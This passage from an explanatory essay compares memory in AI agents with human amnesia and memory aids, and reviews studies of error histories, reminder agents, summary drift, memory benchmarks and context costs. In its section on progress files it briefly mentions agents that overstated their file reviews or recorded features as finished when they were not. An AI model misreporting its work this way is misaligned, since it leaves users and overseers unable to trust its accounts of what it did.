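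All six models were more likely to repeat a failed call when it was in their context. In a choice between four actions, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect, and the error message made little difference. Instructing the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

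The agents companies use today run on much larger models, which probably make better use of error messages. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, Qwen3-8B rarely repeated a call unless the record of it was missing. Gumaan's small models needed the record too. They made exact repeats 2.6 times as often when Gumaan deleted the failed attempt and let them try again, because they were back in the situation that had led to the mistake.

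Another option is to keep the mistake in the history and add a correction. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. The task was to fill the empty places in a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued 319 runs from the point where another model had entered a wrong value. They were given different versions of the history, but the wrong value always stayed in the grid. The table shows how many of the next two or three places that needed a correct value had one at the end.

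| History that the model received | Correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Unedited, with an uninformative note | 51% |
| Unedited, with a note that identified the error and gave the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The informative note marked the wrong answer as wrong, which is information an amnesic patient lacks. It also included the right answer, and most of the improvement was in the place that the note named. The model did worse with the rewritten history than with no edit, even though that history contained the same right answer, perhaps because it gave the model no reason to return to that place. The researchers had turned off Claude Sonnet 5's extended reasoning, and a model that reasoned for longer might have noticed the discrepancy.

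Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, improved the accuracy of non-reasoning models by removing all but the most recent turns. This worked because the old errors existed only in the conversation. If an agent has written a wrong value to a file or database, deleting the mistake from its history doesn't correct the value.

Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar problem in tasks that used everyday apps. When a change had not gone through, the task success rate was 28% if a message falsely reported that it had, compared with 45% if the message correctly reported the failure. When a new database record had been saved but the history reported a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 created the record again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the history correctly reported success.

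## Notebooks, reminders and files in place of memory

The fifth prediction is that agents without memory will depend on external aids. People with amnesia depend on them too, and some do much better with them than others. Their successes and failures help explain what an aid must do to replace memory.

A notebook helps only if its owner remembers to open it, but a reminder, such as a pager message, arrives whether or not the person has the task in mind. People can also use cues that nobody intended as memory aids. The neurologist Oliver Sacks points out in *The Abyss* (2007) that someone with amnesia may notice an empty coffee cup and infer that they drank from it and forgot.

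Such cues are easy to find but incomplete. An earlier essay by Sacks in The New York Review of Books describes Jimmie, who probably had Korsakoff syndrome. He could work out the rough time of year by looking out the window, but in 1975 he believed it was 1945, and seeing children play baseball gave him no reason to doubt it. Similarly, a coding agent can tell from a failing test that something is broken, but not that its last three repairs made the problem worse.

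### The NeuroPage trials

NeuroPage is a service that sends short messages, such as a reminder to take medicine, at times agreed in advance. Staff enter the messages into the system, so the user doesn't have to program a device or remember to check it.

In *Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system* (2001), Wilson, Emslie and colleagues tested a pager with 143 people who had problems with memory, planning, attention or organisation. Most had had a head injury or a stroke. In this crossover trial, one group received the pager after a two-week baseline and returned it seven weeks later, when the other group began using it. More than 80% of those who completed the trial were significantly more successful at everyday tasks, such as keeping appointments, with the pager than at baseline.

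*A paging system for People with Traumatic Brain Injury (TBI)* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2003) gave detailed figures for 63 of the participants, who had each chosen the tasks they wanted reminders for. The table shows the share of these tasks they carried out.

| Period | Group with the pager first | Group with the pager second |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| End of the first seven weeks | 71.8% (with pager) | 49.1% (waiting) |
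| End of the second seven weeks | 67.2% (pager returned) | 73.6% (with pager) |

The waiting group hardly changed until its pagers arrived, so the improvement didn't come from the passage of time or from keeping a record of tasks.

The first group kept most of its improvement after returning the pagers, which would be surprising if the device had only replaced memory. *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008) compared this group with 36 participants who had had strokes. The pager helped the stroke patients too, but they returned to baseline without it. Among the people with traumatic injuries, those with poorer executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions) kept less of the benefit. The researchers suggested that a few weeks of reminders had let some people establish a routine that then sustained itself. The stroke patients had poorer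 executive function, but they were also older and their injuries were more recent, so any of these differences could explain why they lost the benefit.

An agent with fixed weights can't form a routine this way. If a developer takes away its reminders, it should return to its earlier level in the next session, as the stroke patients did.

A later trial tested whether the content of the messages mattered or any regular interruption would help. Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis*, sent 38 people two months of reminders and two months of texts on subjects such as news and sport, in random order. They forgot 9% of their chosen tasks when they received reminders and 31% with the other texts. They were also less distressed while receiving reminders.

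However, their scores on a questionnaire about everyday forgetting were no better. Goodwin and colleagues concluded that reminders help with the specific tasks named in them rather than with memory in general. The 9% and 31% come from the participants' own diaries. Participants knew which kind of message they were getting, and someone who forgets a task may also forget to record it.

### A pager and a checklist

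A written list can work less well than pager messages containing the same information. Fish, Manly and Wilson (2008), in *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits*, compared the two in R.P., a 60-year-old woman with damage to both frontal lobes. Her memory was average for her age. She knew what she had to do and wanted to do it, but often didn't get round to it, and she took about five hours to get ready in the morning.

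R.P. used a checklist of the stages in her routines for two periods of two weeks. The checklist shortened her evening routine by about 13 minutes but made no difference in the morning. She then used a pager for 17 days, receiving 14 messages a day. This cut her morning routine by about an hour and her evening routine by 37 minutes, and she took all her medicine without prompting from her husband. When the researchers withdrew the pager for a week, she immediately returned to her old habits.

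R.P. had filled in the checklist diligently, so neglect doesn't explain why it helped so little. Fish and colleagues suggest that she looked at it in pauses between activities, whereas the pager could interrupt her in the middle of one. Some years earlier, she had exchanged her first pager for an electronic organiser that she programmed herself, but she gradually stopped using the organiser.

This is a single case, and R.P.'s problem wasn't amnesia. She resembles an agent that has an instruction in its context but doesn't act on it, as in the conversations about the cello in the taxi. A longer or better list may not help such an agent much.

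### Patients who kept notes

J.C., a patient of the psychologist Barbara Wilson, became amnesic at 20 after an artery in his brain ruptured. When he entered rehabilitation, he reportedly couldn't remember anything from one minute to the next. Over the next ten years he built and refined a sophisticated system of external aids that compensated for many of his problems.

The magazine Undark describes Angie, a manager with a memory impairment who took notes while her employees talked and then repeated their points back to them. They thought this was an open style of leadership. She found keeping up appearances exhausting and eventually retired early.

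Henry Molaison isn't known to have relied on notes, but he compensated in other ways. MacKay, Johnson and Hadley (2013), in *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II*, found that he overused people's names when he spoke. He sometimes called a man "her", but he never called a man by a woman's name, so names were safer for him than pronouns. He could use names this way without remembering anything from one sentence to the next, whereas to use a notebook he would have had to realise that there was something to look up.

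The English musician Clive Wearing kept a notebook, but it hardly helped him. A brain infection in 1985 left him with a memory span of seconds, and he constantly felt that he had just woken up for the first time. According to Sacks, he wrote in his journal at 2:10 one afternoon that he was now properly awake, and made similar entries at 2:14 and 2:35. He contradicted or crossed out earlier entries because he couldn't believe them, and once wrote that he "awoke for the first time, despite my previous claims." The journal soon ran to hundreds of pages, but he might have gained little from it even if he had believed it, since he recorded almost nothing except that he was awake.

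Not everyone with severe amnesia shows distrust like Wearing's. Sacks once covered up three objects and had Jimmie write down their names. When Sacks showed him the paper, Jimmie was astonished and didn't remember writing on it, but he acknowledged that the handwriting was his own.

### Four conditions

These cases suggest four conditions for an aid to replace the memory of a particular fact. Someone has to write the fact down. The person or agent who needs it has to consult the note at the right moment and understand it. Finally, they have to believe the note if it is true and reject it if it is false or out of date.

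If any of these steps fails, the aid fails. The chance that a true note does its work is therefore

$$P = p_{\text{written}} \times p_{\text{consulted}} \times p_{\text{understood}} \times p_{\text{trusted}},$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each is 90%, the aid works only about 66% of the time, and perfect note-taking would raise this to just 73%. NeuroPage improves the chance that people consult a note, but it relies on them and the staff to choose the right messages.

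Agents often fail to write down what they will need. The coding agent that Woolford and Suzuki studied recorded its key decision only in private reasoning, which compaction removed. The memory systems in the Hangman experiment saved the conversation but not the secret word. In both cases a sentence or less would have been enough, so the difficulty was choosing what to record.

A scaffold that loads an agent's notes automatically ensures that the agent has them, but the agent may still fail to apply a rule from them 200 steps later. Similarly, R.P. could have a checklist in front of her and still spend the morning on something else.

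A note also has to make sense to a reader who has forgotten everything the writer knew. "Use the second method, the first one broke things" is useless to an agent that doesn't remember trying either method. A better note would name the two methods, describe the failure and give a command that reproduces it. Like Angie, who habitually repeated what she had heard, an agent could also restate a user's instruction and ask for confirmation before storing it, while the user is still there to correct it.

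Agents trust some notes that are wrong and ignore some that are right. In *SEAR*, every later session accepted a faulty test that an earlier one had stored as a fact. The agents in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* kept repeating a failed experiment although their instruction file correctly prohibited it. Wearing could not verify that he had been awake at 2:10, but an agent can often check a note by running a test or opening a file. Checking every note would take too long, so it makes sense to check mainly those that would cause serious problems if they were wrong.

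### Files in long coding projects

Developers of coding agents often meet these conditions with ordinary files. The agent keeps a progress file that records what it has finished, what failed and what it planned to do next. A task list shows whether each required feature is done. A version control tool such as Git stores successive states of the code, each with a short message about what changed, so the agent can compare them or return to an earlier one.

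A typical session starts with an instruction to read the progress file and the recent history. The agent runs the program's tests to check that it still works, then chooses one unfinished item from the task list. After completing and testing that item, the agent saves the new code to the version history and updates the progress file and task list. If the session ends unexpectedly, the agent loses only the work since the last save.

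These records make up for one another's weaknesses. An agent might write in its progress file that it has finished a feature when it hasn't, as the agents that overstated their file reviews did. The version history is harder to get wrong, because the tool stores the code. But it shows the reason for a change only if the agent explained it, and it omits failed attempts that the agent deleted before saving. The progress file can record both the reasons and the failed attempts. The task list prevents an agent in a new session from seeing a program that mostly works and assuming that the project is complete.

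When an agent ports a program to another programming language, the old version is a very good external aid throughout. An agent that has forgotten how a feature should behave can read the original code or run it. In 2026 Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is about five times what fits in a context window of a million tokens, so no agent could have held the whole program in context. The port is impressive evidence that agents can complete a large project without seeing all of the code at once, but it is weaker evidence about projects that have no finished original to consult.

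### An agent that reminds another agent

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that sends an agent reminders as it works. They wanted to prevent what they call behavioural state decay, in which information stops influencing an agent's actions even though it may still be in the context. For example, an agent may learn that a command doesn't work and later try a nearly identical one.

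In one system, a working agent carries out the task while a second model, called the memory agent, follows its work. Before each step, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own stored notes. It then adds new notes or deletes old ones. Finally, it either puts a short reminder into the working agent's context for the next step or adds nothing.

The store separates stable facts, such as the user's requirements and file locations, from a record of what the agent has tried and how it turned out. The memory agent also keeps notes, hidden from the working agent, on progress and unresolved risks. NeuroPage's users choose their messages in advance, but the memory agent has to judge what is important and when to mention it.

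Wu and colleagues at Meta tested the system on 85 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 278 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench. The memory agent was always Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Working agent | Success without reminders | Success with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
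| τ²-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

In one conversation, an airline customer claimed to be a Gold member, but the airline's records showed an ordinary membership. Without reminders, the agent awarded compensation based on the customer's claim. In the run with reminders, the memory agent told it to rely on the verified record.

On Terminal-Bench, the reminders helped Sonnet 4.5 complete seven more tasks and Opus 4.6 two more. Opus's gain could easily be chance. Sonnet's is hard to interpret because the memory agent was a stronger model than Sonnet, so some of the gain may have come from its advice rather than from memory.

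The researchers also tried several variants on τ²-Bench, with Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent. The full system scored 61.2% in this comparison, slightly less than in the main results.

| What the working agent received | Success |
|---|---|
| No help | 55.0% |
| The whole store of notes at every step | 58.6% |
| Reminders from a model with no stored notes | 60.8% |
| Reminders from stored notes when the memory agent chose | 61.2% |
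| Reminders from stored notes at every step | 61.5% |

Selected reminders worked better than constant access to all the notes, but only by about seven conversations. R.P. similarly did better with the pager than with the checklist. Reminders without any stored notes did almost as well as the full system, which suggests that much of the improvement came from a stronger model's second opinion rather than from memory.

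Wu and colleagues emphasise a different average, which gives equal weight to the airline, retail and telecoms conversations. The full system scored 64.3% on that measure, compared with 61.0% without stored notes. The notes helped with airline and retail customers, but with telecoms customers the version without them scored almost nine percentage points higher.

A poor memory agent can be worse than none. The average score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693 when Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, gave reminders to a larger Qwen model. The score rose to 0.734 after the researchers trained the smaller model for the role. Even Opus 4.6 sometimes gave reminders that presented a guess too confidently, repeated what the working agent already knew or raised a needless concern that led to extra checks. The system makes notes easier to consult, but the working agent must still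 judge whether to believe each reminder.

### Distortion by repeated summarising

An agent that works for months accumulates too many notes to read at once, so it has to shorten them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how shortening notes can change their meaning. A user says, "I like mild spicy food." The agent summarizes this as liking spicy food and then, in a later summary, as loving very spicy food. It then recommends chicken wings with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli.

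Each change in this example is small. But the agent writes every summary from the previous one, so it cannot notice that the word "mild" is missing.

Lam and colleagues propose keeping an unaltered log of what the user said and did, and periodically correcting the agent's summaries against it. If each rewriting of a summary adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total error after $T$ rewritings could reach $T\varepsilon$. Correcting the summary after every $N$ rewritings limits the error to about $N\varepsilon$, plus anything the correction missed. With 100 rewritings and a correction after every ten, the limit falls from $100\varepsilon$ to about $10\varepsilon$.

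This argument assumes that the corrections work, but Lam and colleagues didn't test their proposal experimentally. A small error in the text can also do great harm, as the loss of one word did here. Still, the growing loss of rules on ProgramBench showed that the basic problem is real. Even with a log, an agent that is too strict about old records might reject a genuine change, such as a user's new address.

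Human memories also change with use. According to *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* (Staniloiu and Markowitsch, 2012), when a person recalls an event, the brain stores it again in a new context, so its storage is never final. A paper notebook has the advantage that its entries don't change. An agent that keeps overwriting its notes with new summaries loses this advantage, though it could easily keep the originals and use the summaries to find what it needs in them.

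### Otto's notebook

If an agent's files are reliable, it may seem wrong to call it memoryless. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered a similar case in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

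In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers don't count every written record as part of someone's mind. They count the notebook of Otto, a fictional man with Alzheimer's disease, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and accepts what it says without hesitation. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

An agent whose scaffold loads its notes at the start of every session has easier access to them than Otto does to his notebook. For a notebook to work like memory, its user must also accept its contents automatically, but an agent that did so would believe the note about very spicy food. Automatic acceptance is safer for Otto because he wrote his notebook himself and nobody rewrites it. An agent's notes may come from another model, and the agent may never have seen the original wording.

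An agent with reliable files is no longer memoryless in the sense used here, because it carries some of its own experience into later sessions. Natangelo would presumably object that Otto, too, is only rereading a diary.

The agent still has no memory of anything it didn't record, and its files can't give it the kind of skill that H.D. gained through practice.

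## How much memory improves agents' work

Besides using progress files, developers can give an agent memory by keeping the full record of its work in the context, searching old records for useful passages or training the model on those records. Researchers comparing these designs have found that memory sometimes helps a great deal and sometimes makes the agent less accurate. Much depends on whether the design discards information the task needs.

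### Five designs

Suppose an agent maintains an online shop. In March, after a long search, it discovers that updating a certain software library breaks the payment page. In June, a user asks it to update all the libraries. Whether the agent breaks the payment page depends on how it stored the discovery.

The simplest design keeps the whole record in the context window. Every command and error message from March is still there in June if the window hasn't filled up, but the model has to find a few relevant lines among perhaps a million tokens.

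A summary takes much less space but may omit the one detail that matters. One that reads only "fixed a fault on the payment page" is useless in June because it doesn't mention the library.

Retrieval keeps the original record outside the context and fetches pieces of it. In a common version, a program cuts the record into passages, and a neural network converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the new request in the same way and compares its embedding $q$ with the embedding $d$ of each passage:

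$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}.$$

It then puts the few passages with the highest scores into the context. For a request to update the libraries, the March passage may score well, but fifty routine passages about libraries may score higher. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, point out that a few passages may also be too little when the answer depends on a whole session. Luo and colleagues note that a fact that is no longer true can still match a request closely, so the agent has no sign that it is out of date. Some systems therefore give recent or important passages extra weight.

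Distillation turns past attempts into lessons. After the trouble in March, the agent could write, "Test the payment page after every library update." Luo and colleagues distinguish reflection, which corrects or comments on a single attempt, from experience, which draws a general rule from many similar ones. A rule is short and can apply to situations that no old record matches, but it may leave out the conditions under which it holds. If the fault affected only one version of the library, the agent could keep running an unnecessary test for years.

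Finally, a developer can train the model's weights on the records. The agent then doesn't need to search for them or have extra text in its context. But training doesn't reliably preserve exact details, can weaken older skills, and leaves nothing that a person can easily read or delete. Hu and colleagues say that memory in the weights is largely confined to academic research and is usually less capable than commercial systems that store text.

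### Removing one layer at a time

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built an agent with different kinds of memory that they could switch off separately. It plays Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player chooses a route past monsters and gradually builds a deck. Card draws and rewards are random, so the agent can't win by memorising a route. A typical game takes about 80 minutes and requires 67 strategic decisions from the model, while simple programs and a cheaper model handle about 500 smaller ones. Human players win 16% of their games at the lowest difficulty.

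The agent never sees a transcript of its earlier decisions. For each strategic decision, a program writes a new prompt from five layers:

- fixed instructions
- the format of the present situation and the legal moves
- the relevant rules of the game
- summaries of earlier games
- strategic guides, each with a trigger that determines when it appears.

The agent can carry a short strategic note from one decision to the next, but the prompt stays at around 5,000 tokens however long the game lasts.

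Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games at the lowest difficulty in each of five conditions. A win scored 100 points, and a loss scored according to how far the agent got.

| What the agent had | Wins out of 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no guides or summaries | 3 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no guides or summaries | 4 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and guides written by people | 6 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt and guides made from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
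| Full prompt, guides written by people and summaries of earlier games | 6 | 82.1 |

The guides seem to help, but ten games per condition are too few to be sure. If the guides made no difference, a gap as large as three wins versus six would still appear in about 37% of such experiments. Combining the conditions gives 18 wins in 30 games with guides and 7 in 20 without, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

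Even a real improvement here would be weak evidence that the agent can learn from experience. People wrote one set of guides and the templates for the other, so the agent was like a player who had read a strategy book. The summaries of earlier games are closer to episodic memory, and they added no wins.

A second experiment is more relevant to learning. The agent moved up a level of difficulty after each win, and in some series of games it could update its summaries and guides after every game. It reached levels 6 to 8 in those series, compared with levels 2 to 4 when it couldn't update them. But this measures only the highest level the agent attempted, which also depends on luck and on how many games it played.

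Stored experience may not transfer well between models. Cheng and colleagues gave the memory they had developed with Gemini to two other models, which played five games with it and five without. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game with or without the memory. DeepSeek's drop could be due to chance, given so few games, but a developer who replaces the model behind an agent can't assume that the agent's old notes will still help.

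The researchers also ran two publicly available agents that play the same game while keeping a growing transcript. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost all five of their games. One of them often submitted invalid moves, and both differed from the researchers' agent in several other ways, so we can't conclude that the transcript caused their losses. The results do show that an agent can play this game quite well without a growing transcript. The cards in the deck, the player's health and the position on the map already reflect the earlier decisions, so the agent seldom needs to know how it reached that state.

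### Models that use notes better

Anthropic tested memory on the game Slay the Spire when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Access to persistent files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved the performance of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also reached the last part of the game three times as often. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores, so the absolute improvement could be large or small.

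The comparison suggests that how much memory helps depends on the model using it. Fable 5 may write more useful notes, or it may get more out of the same notes. Researchers could find out which by giving each model the other's notes.

Even a strong model can fail to check its memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, lists some of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers. In one case, Claude risked disrupting a meeting because it hadn't checked its memory, which contained a solution.

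### Four abilities

Remembering a customer's address is a different ability from learning to classify complaints, so a single score for memory can hide large differences between abilities. Hu and colleagues therefore built MemoryAgentBench, a set of 2,071 questions that tests four abilities. Agents receive texts of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens in pieces, as they would in real use, and have to store what they need before they know all the questions.

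Accurate retrieval means finding a particular piece of information. In one task, the agent reads a novel, then sees up to five events from it and has to choose which event came next.

Test-time learning means picking up a new task from examples without further training. For instance, the agent reads messages from bank customers, each labelled with one of 77 categories, and then has to label new ones.

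Long-range understanding depends on information spread across the whole text. The agent might have to summarise a novel in about a thousand words or solve a detective story.

Selective forgetting means discarding information that is no longer valid. The researchers give the agent a fact, later give it a contradictory version, and tell it to rely on the later one. Some questions combine several facts, such as where a person's spouse died. If the agent uses an outdated fact about whom the person married, it will look up where the wrong spouse died.

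Hu and colleagues tested agents that kept everything in a long context, agents that searched stored text, and agents that could search and reflect several times before answering. None of the methods mastered all four abilities.

A memory design that helps with one ability can get in the way of another. A summary of a novel may preserve the plot but lose the details needed to answer a retrieval question. Searching for passages finds those details but doesn't connect them into a plot. A complete record contains both, but it also keeps every outdated fact alongside its replacement.

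### Records of up to four million tokens

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use the records that agents produce. The test was a guessing game in which a player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon, a character from a video game series. The player can use a tool to list characters with certain attributes. After each wrong guess, the game reveals which attributes match and whether numbers such as strength are too high or too low.

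A program played the game and produced records 32,000 to 4 million tokens long. The models then answered questions about these records, such as how often an item had appeared or which character fitted all the clues.

Scores fell as the records grew. At 1 million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 40 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 below 30. Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at 2 million. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks.

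Some of the success at shorter lengths came from knowledge the models already had. GPT-4.1 correctly identified the hidden character about 30 to 40% of the time in shorter records. When the researchers replaced every name and attribute with a code, such as "Item_84", nearly all the models scored close to zero on this task, because they had to combine the clues and could no longer rely on what they knew about Pokémon.

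Fang and colleagues found that, at most record lengths, the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with the whole record than with a memory system. They tested ordinary retrieval and three more elaborate systems. One of these, MemoryOS, was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the records grew.

The researchers think the systems failed because this puzzle requires every clue. Suppose there are 20 clues and a search has a 95% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the search finds all 20 only

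$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

of the time. In the online shop, by contrast, one passage about the library would have been enough. The memory systems also had to handle long lists from tools, which their methods of extracting facts from text suit poorly.

An agent playing the game itself could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping a list of the characters that were still possible and shortening it after each guess. It would then need only the latest list. The poor results are therefore evidence against saving fragments of a record and searching them later, but they don't show that an agent's own working notes would fail.

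### Why a longer context can lower accuracy

Goel and Zhu (2025), in *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, found that giving a model more information can make it do worse, even though it could ignore whatever it doesn't need. They had language models play pairs of characters who met for 40 conversations in a row. In each conversation, each character had a private goal, such as persuading the other to give money to a charity. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024 or earlier.

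When the models received complete transcripts of all previous conversations, they became worse at reaching their goals and staying in character as the transcripts accumulated. Some confused the current conversation with an old one or took on the other character's personality.

Goel and Zhu then replaced each transcript with a 200- to 300-word summary of what had happened, which negotiating tactics had worked and what the character had learned about the other person. Performance improved significantly, although the models now had less information. The summaries also picked out the successful tactics for the model, so their shorter length may not explain all of the improvement.

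The summaries were not enough in a set of harder scenarios that required an understanding of earlier conversations. The models stayed in character but reached their goals much less often, and people did significantly better. GPT-4 did most of the grading. It had rated believability too high in late conversations, so the researchers gave it a checklist of common failures and checked by hand how it used the list.

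Part of the reason for the harm lies in how attention works. To produce the next token, the network gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose one token matters, its score is higher than the others by $g$, and the other $n-1$ tokens all have the same score. The share of attention that goes to the important token is

$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}.$$

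With $g = 10$, this share is about 96% in a context of 1,000 tokens and about 2% in one of a million. To keep it at 96% at a million tokens, $g$ would have to rise by about 7. Real models perform many such calculations in parallel and in sequence, and training on long texts can teach them to separate important tokens more sharply. This may be one reason some models lose much less accuracy than others.

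In practice, the other tokens don't all have the same low score. An agent's record contains old versions of files, abandoned plans and instructions the user later changed, many of them very similar to the current ones. It also contains the agent's own mistakes, which some models tend to continue.

The total length of a record matters less than how much of it a model needs to answer the question. Fang and colleagues explain the decline in their scores by the minimum number of tokens a model must use to reach the answer. Finding an answer in one line of a very long record can be easier than comparing two huge lists in a shorter one.

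They also compared records of similar total length, some with many short exchanges and others with fewer long ones. The models often did better with fewer exchanges on questions about the game's replies, because there were fewer changes to follow. They did better with many short exchanges on questions about the tool's output, because each list was easier to search.

LongMemEval, a test of memory for conversations, can distinguish failures to find information from failures to use it. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes its three versions. One gives the model only the conversations that contain the answer, while the other two hide them among about 50 or 500 conversations. If a model answers correctly in the short version but wrongly in the long ones, the extra text caused the errors. If it fails in all three, better search won't help.

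### The cost of rereading

A transcript also used to be far more expensive than a short prompt. Suppose each step of a task adds 500 tokens to the context. Because the model processes the whole context again at every step, the number of tokens it reads over $n$ steps is

$$500 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Over 1,000 steps, an agent that rereads the transcript at every step reads about 250 million tokens. An agent that builds a new 5,000-token prompt for each step reads only 5 million. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, rereading the transcript would cost about $2,000, and the short prompts would cost $40.

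Companies charge much less for text that the model has already processed, because they can save the intermediate calculations. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut this charge by 75% with Fable 5.1. For Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a discount of 98%. With that discount, reading the transcript costs about $44, almost the same as the short prompts, which get little discount if most of their text is new each time. (This leaves out the cost of the model's output and any charge for saving the calculations.)

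Cost is therefore a much weaker reason to avoid long transcripts than it was, but context windows still limit their length. After 1,000 steps, this transcript would fill half of Fable 5.2's million-token window. *Context as an Environment* uses a test with histories of 10 million tokens, which no current model can read at once.

### Whether agents need to learn in their weights

Researchers disagree about whether long contexts and good files will be enough or agents will have to keep learning by updating their weights. Behrouz and colleagues attempt the second approach with a network whose parts update at different speeds. Karpathy's proposal that models write down general lessons for themselves is closer to the first.

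The best argument for keeping memory in files is that agents already achieve a lot with fixed weights. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 changed code throughout a 50-million-line program in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A program that large cannot fit in a context window, so the model did the work without holding all of it at once. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 did more than a week of largely independent genomics research.

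People can also read memory files, correct mistakes in them and delete a customer's private details. Agents can share the files, so one agent's discovery can be available to a thousand others within seconds. If Fable 5 really benefits more from files than its predecessor did, file-based memory may keep improving as developers release better models, without any new method of learning.

The best argument for having agents learn by updating their weights is that people can't write down everything they learn. H.D. entered data at a professional speed but could hardly describe her job. An experienced programmer often senses that a piece of code will cause trouble before they can explain why. An agent that stores what it learns only in files starts every session with excellent notes but no skill gained from earlier sessions. As the notes grow, the agent has to use more of its context to read them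 or rely on a search that may miss the relevant ones.

Luo and colleagues call continual learning the ultimate requirement for agents. They argue that an agent must turn its memories into reusable knowledge or remain stuck in trial and error. That knowledge can be a written rule, so their argument supports storing distilled lessons as well as changing the model's weights.

Both arguments have gaps. The examples in favour of files come from a company describing its own products, and much of the work was programming, where the code preserves the results. The argument for weights relies on an analogy with people, but people have to practise many skills that a model already has on release. A model that has learned from millions of programs may need only a few facts about a new one.

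The disagreement is about how much of an expert's advantage can be put into words. To measure this, researchers could have three copies of one agent do the same job for several months. One copy would keep notes, another would have its weights trained on its work each night, and the third would do both. If the copy with only notes stopped improving while the others continued, that would be good evidence for learning in the weights. So far, notes seem to be enough for facts, decisions and explicit rules, as in the test with the two login modules, but there is much less evidence about skills.

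### Whether progress measures test memory

Herd's suggestion that METR's tasks may need little memory is plausible, because a task can be long without needing much memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes three things that can vary independently: the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can read, and whether a system retains information over time.

Some long tasks need little memory. Slay the Spire 2 takes hundreds of decisions, but Gemini won three games out of ten with no stored guides, summaries or transcript. Porting a program also needs little memory, because the agent can always look at the original. In the compaction experiments by Salle and colleagues, most scores barely changed when the agents lost parts of their history.

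Since METR's human times come from newcomers, its tasks don't require memory of earlier work on a project. But some, such as debugging a complex system, seem to require memory within the task, and an agent's context window may be enough for that. Longer time horizons could therefore reflect better use of memory within a session, while showing almost nothing about memory between sessions. Herd's suggestion is convincing only for memory between sessions.

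OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks also rose quickly, and those tasks are closer to ordinary employment. It is unclear how much they depended on a project's history, or how much of that history the agents could find in files. Chen, Wang and Qu consider it an open problem how much of an agent's success on long tasks comes from the model and how much from its scaffold, the surrounding software that often includes some form of memory.

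Comparing agents with newcomers instead of experienced employees can make a large difference to their measured time horizon. Suppose a task takes a contractor two hours but takes an employee who knows the project half an hour. An agent that succeeds at such tasks half the time has a time horizon of two hours on METR's scale, but only half an hour if the employee's time is used instead. To measure what memory contributes, researchers could give agents and people ten tasks in a row on the same project. People would probably get faster. An agent that took as long on the tenth task as on the first, and made the same mistakes, would be failing to learn from the earlier tasks, which a test of separate tasks can't detect.

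## Goal drift over a long record of past actions

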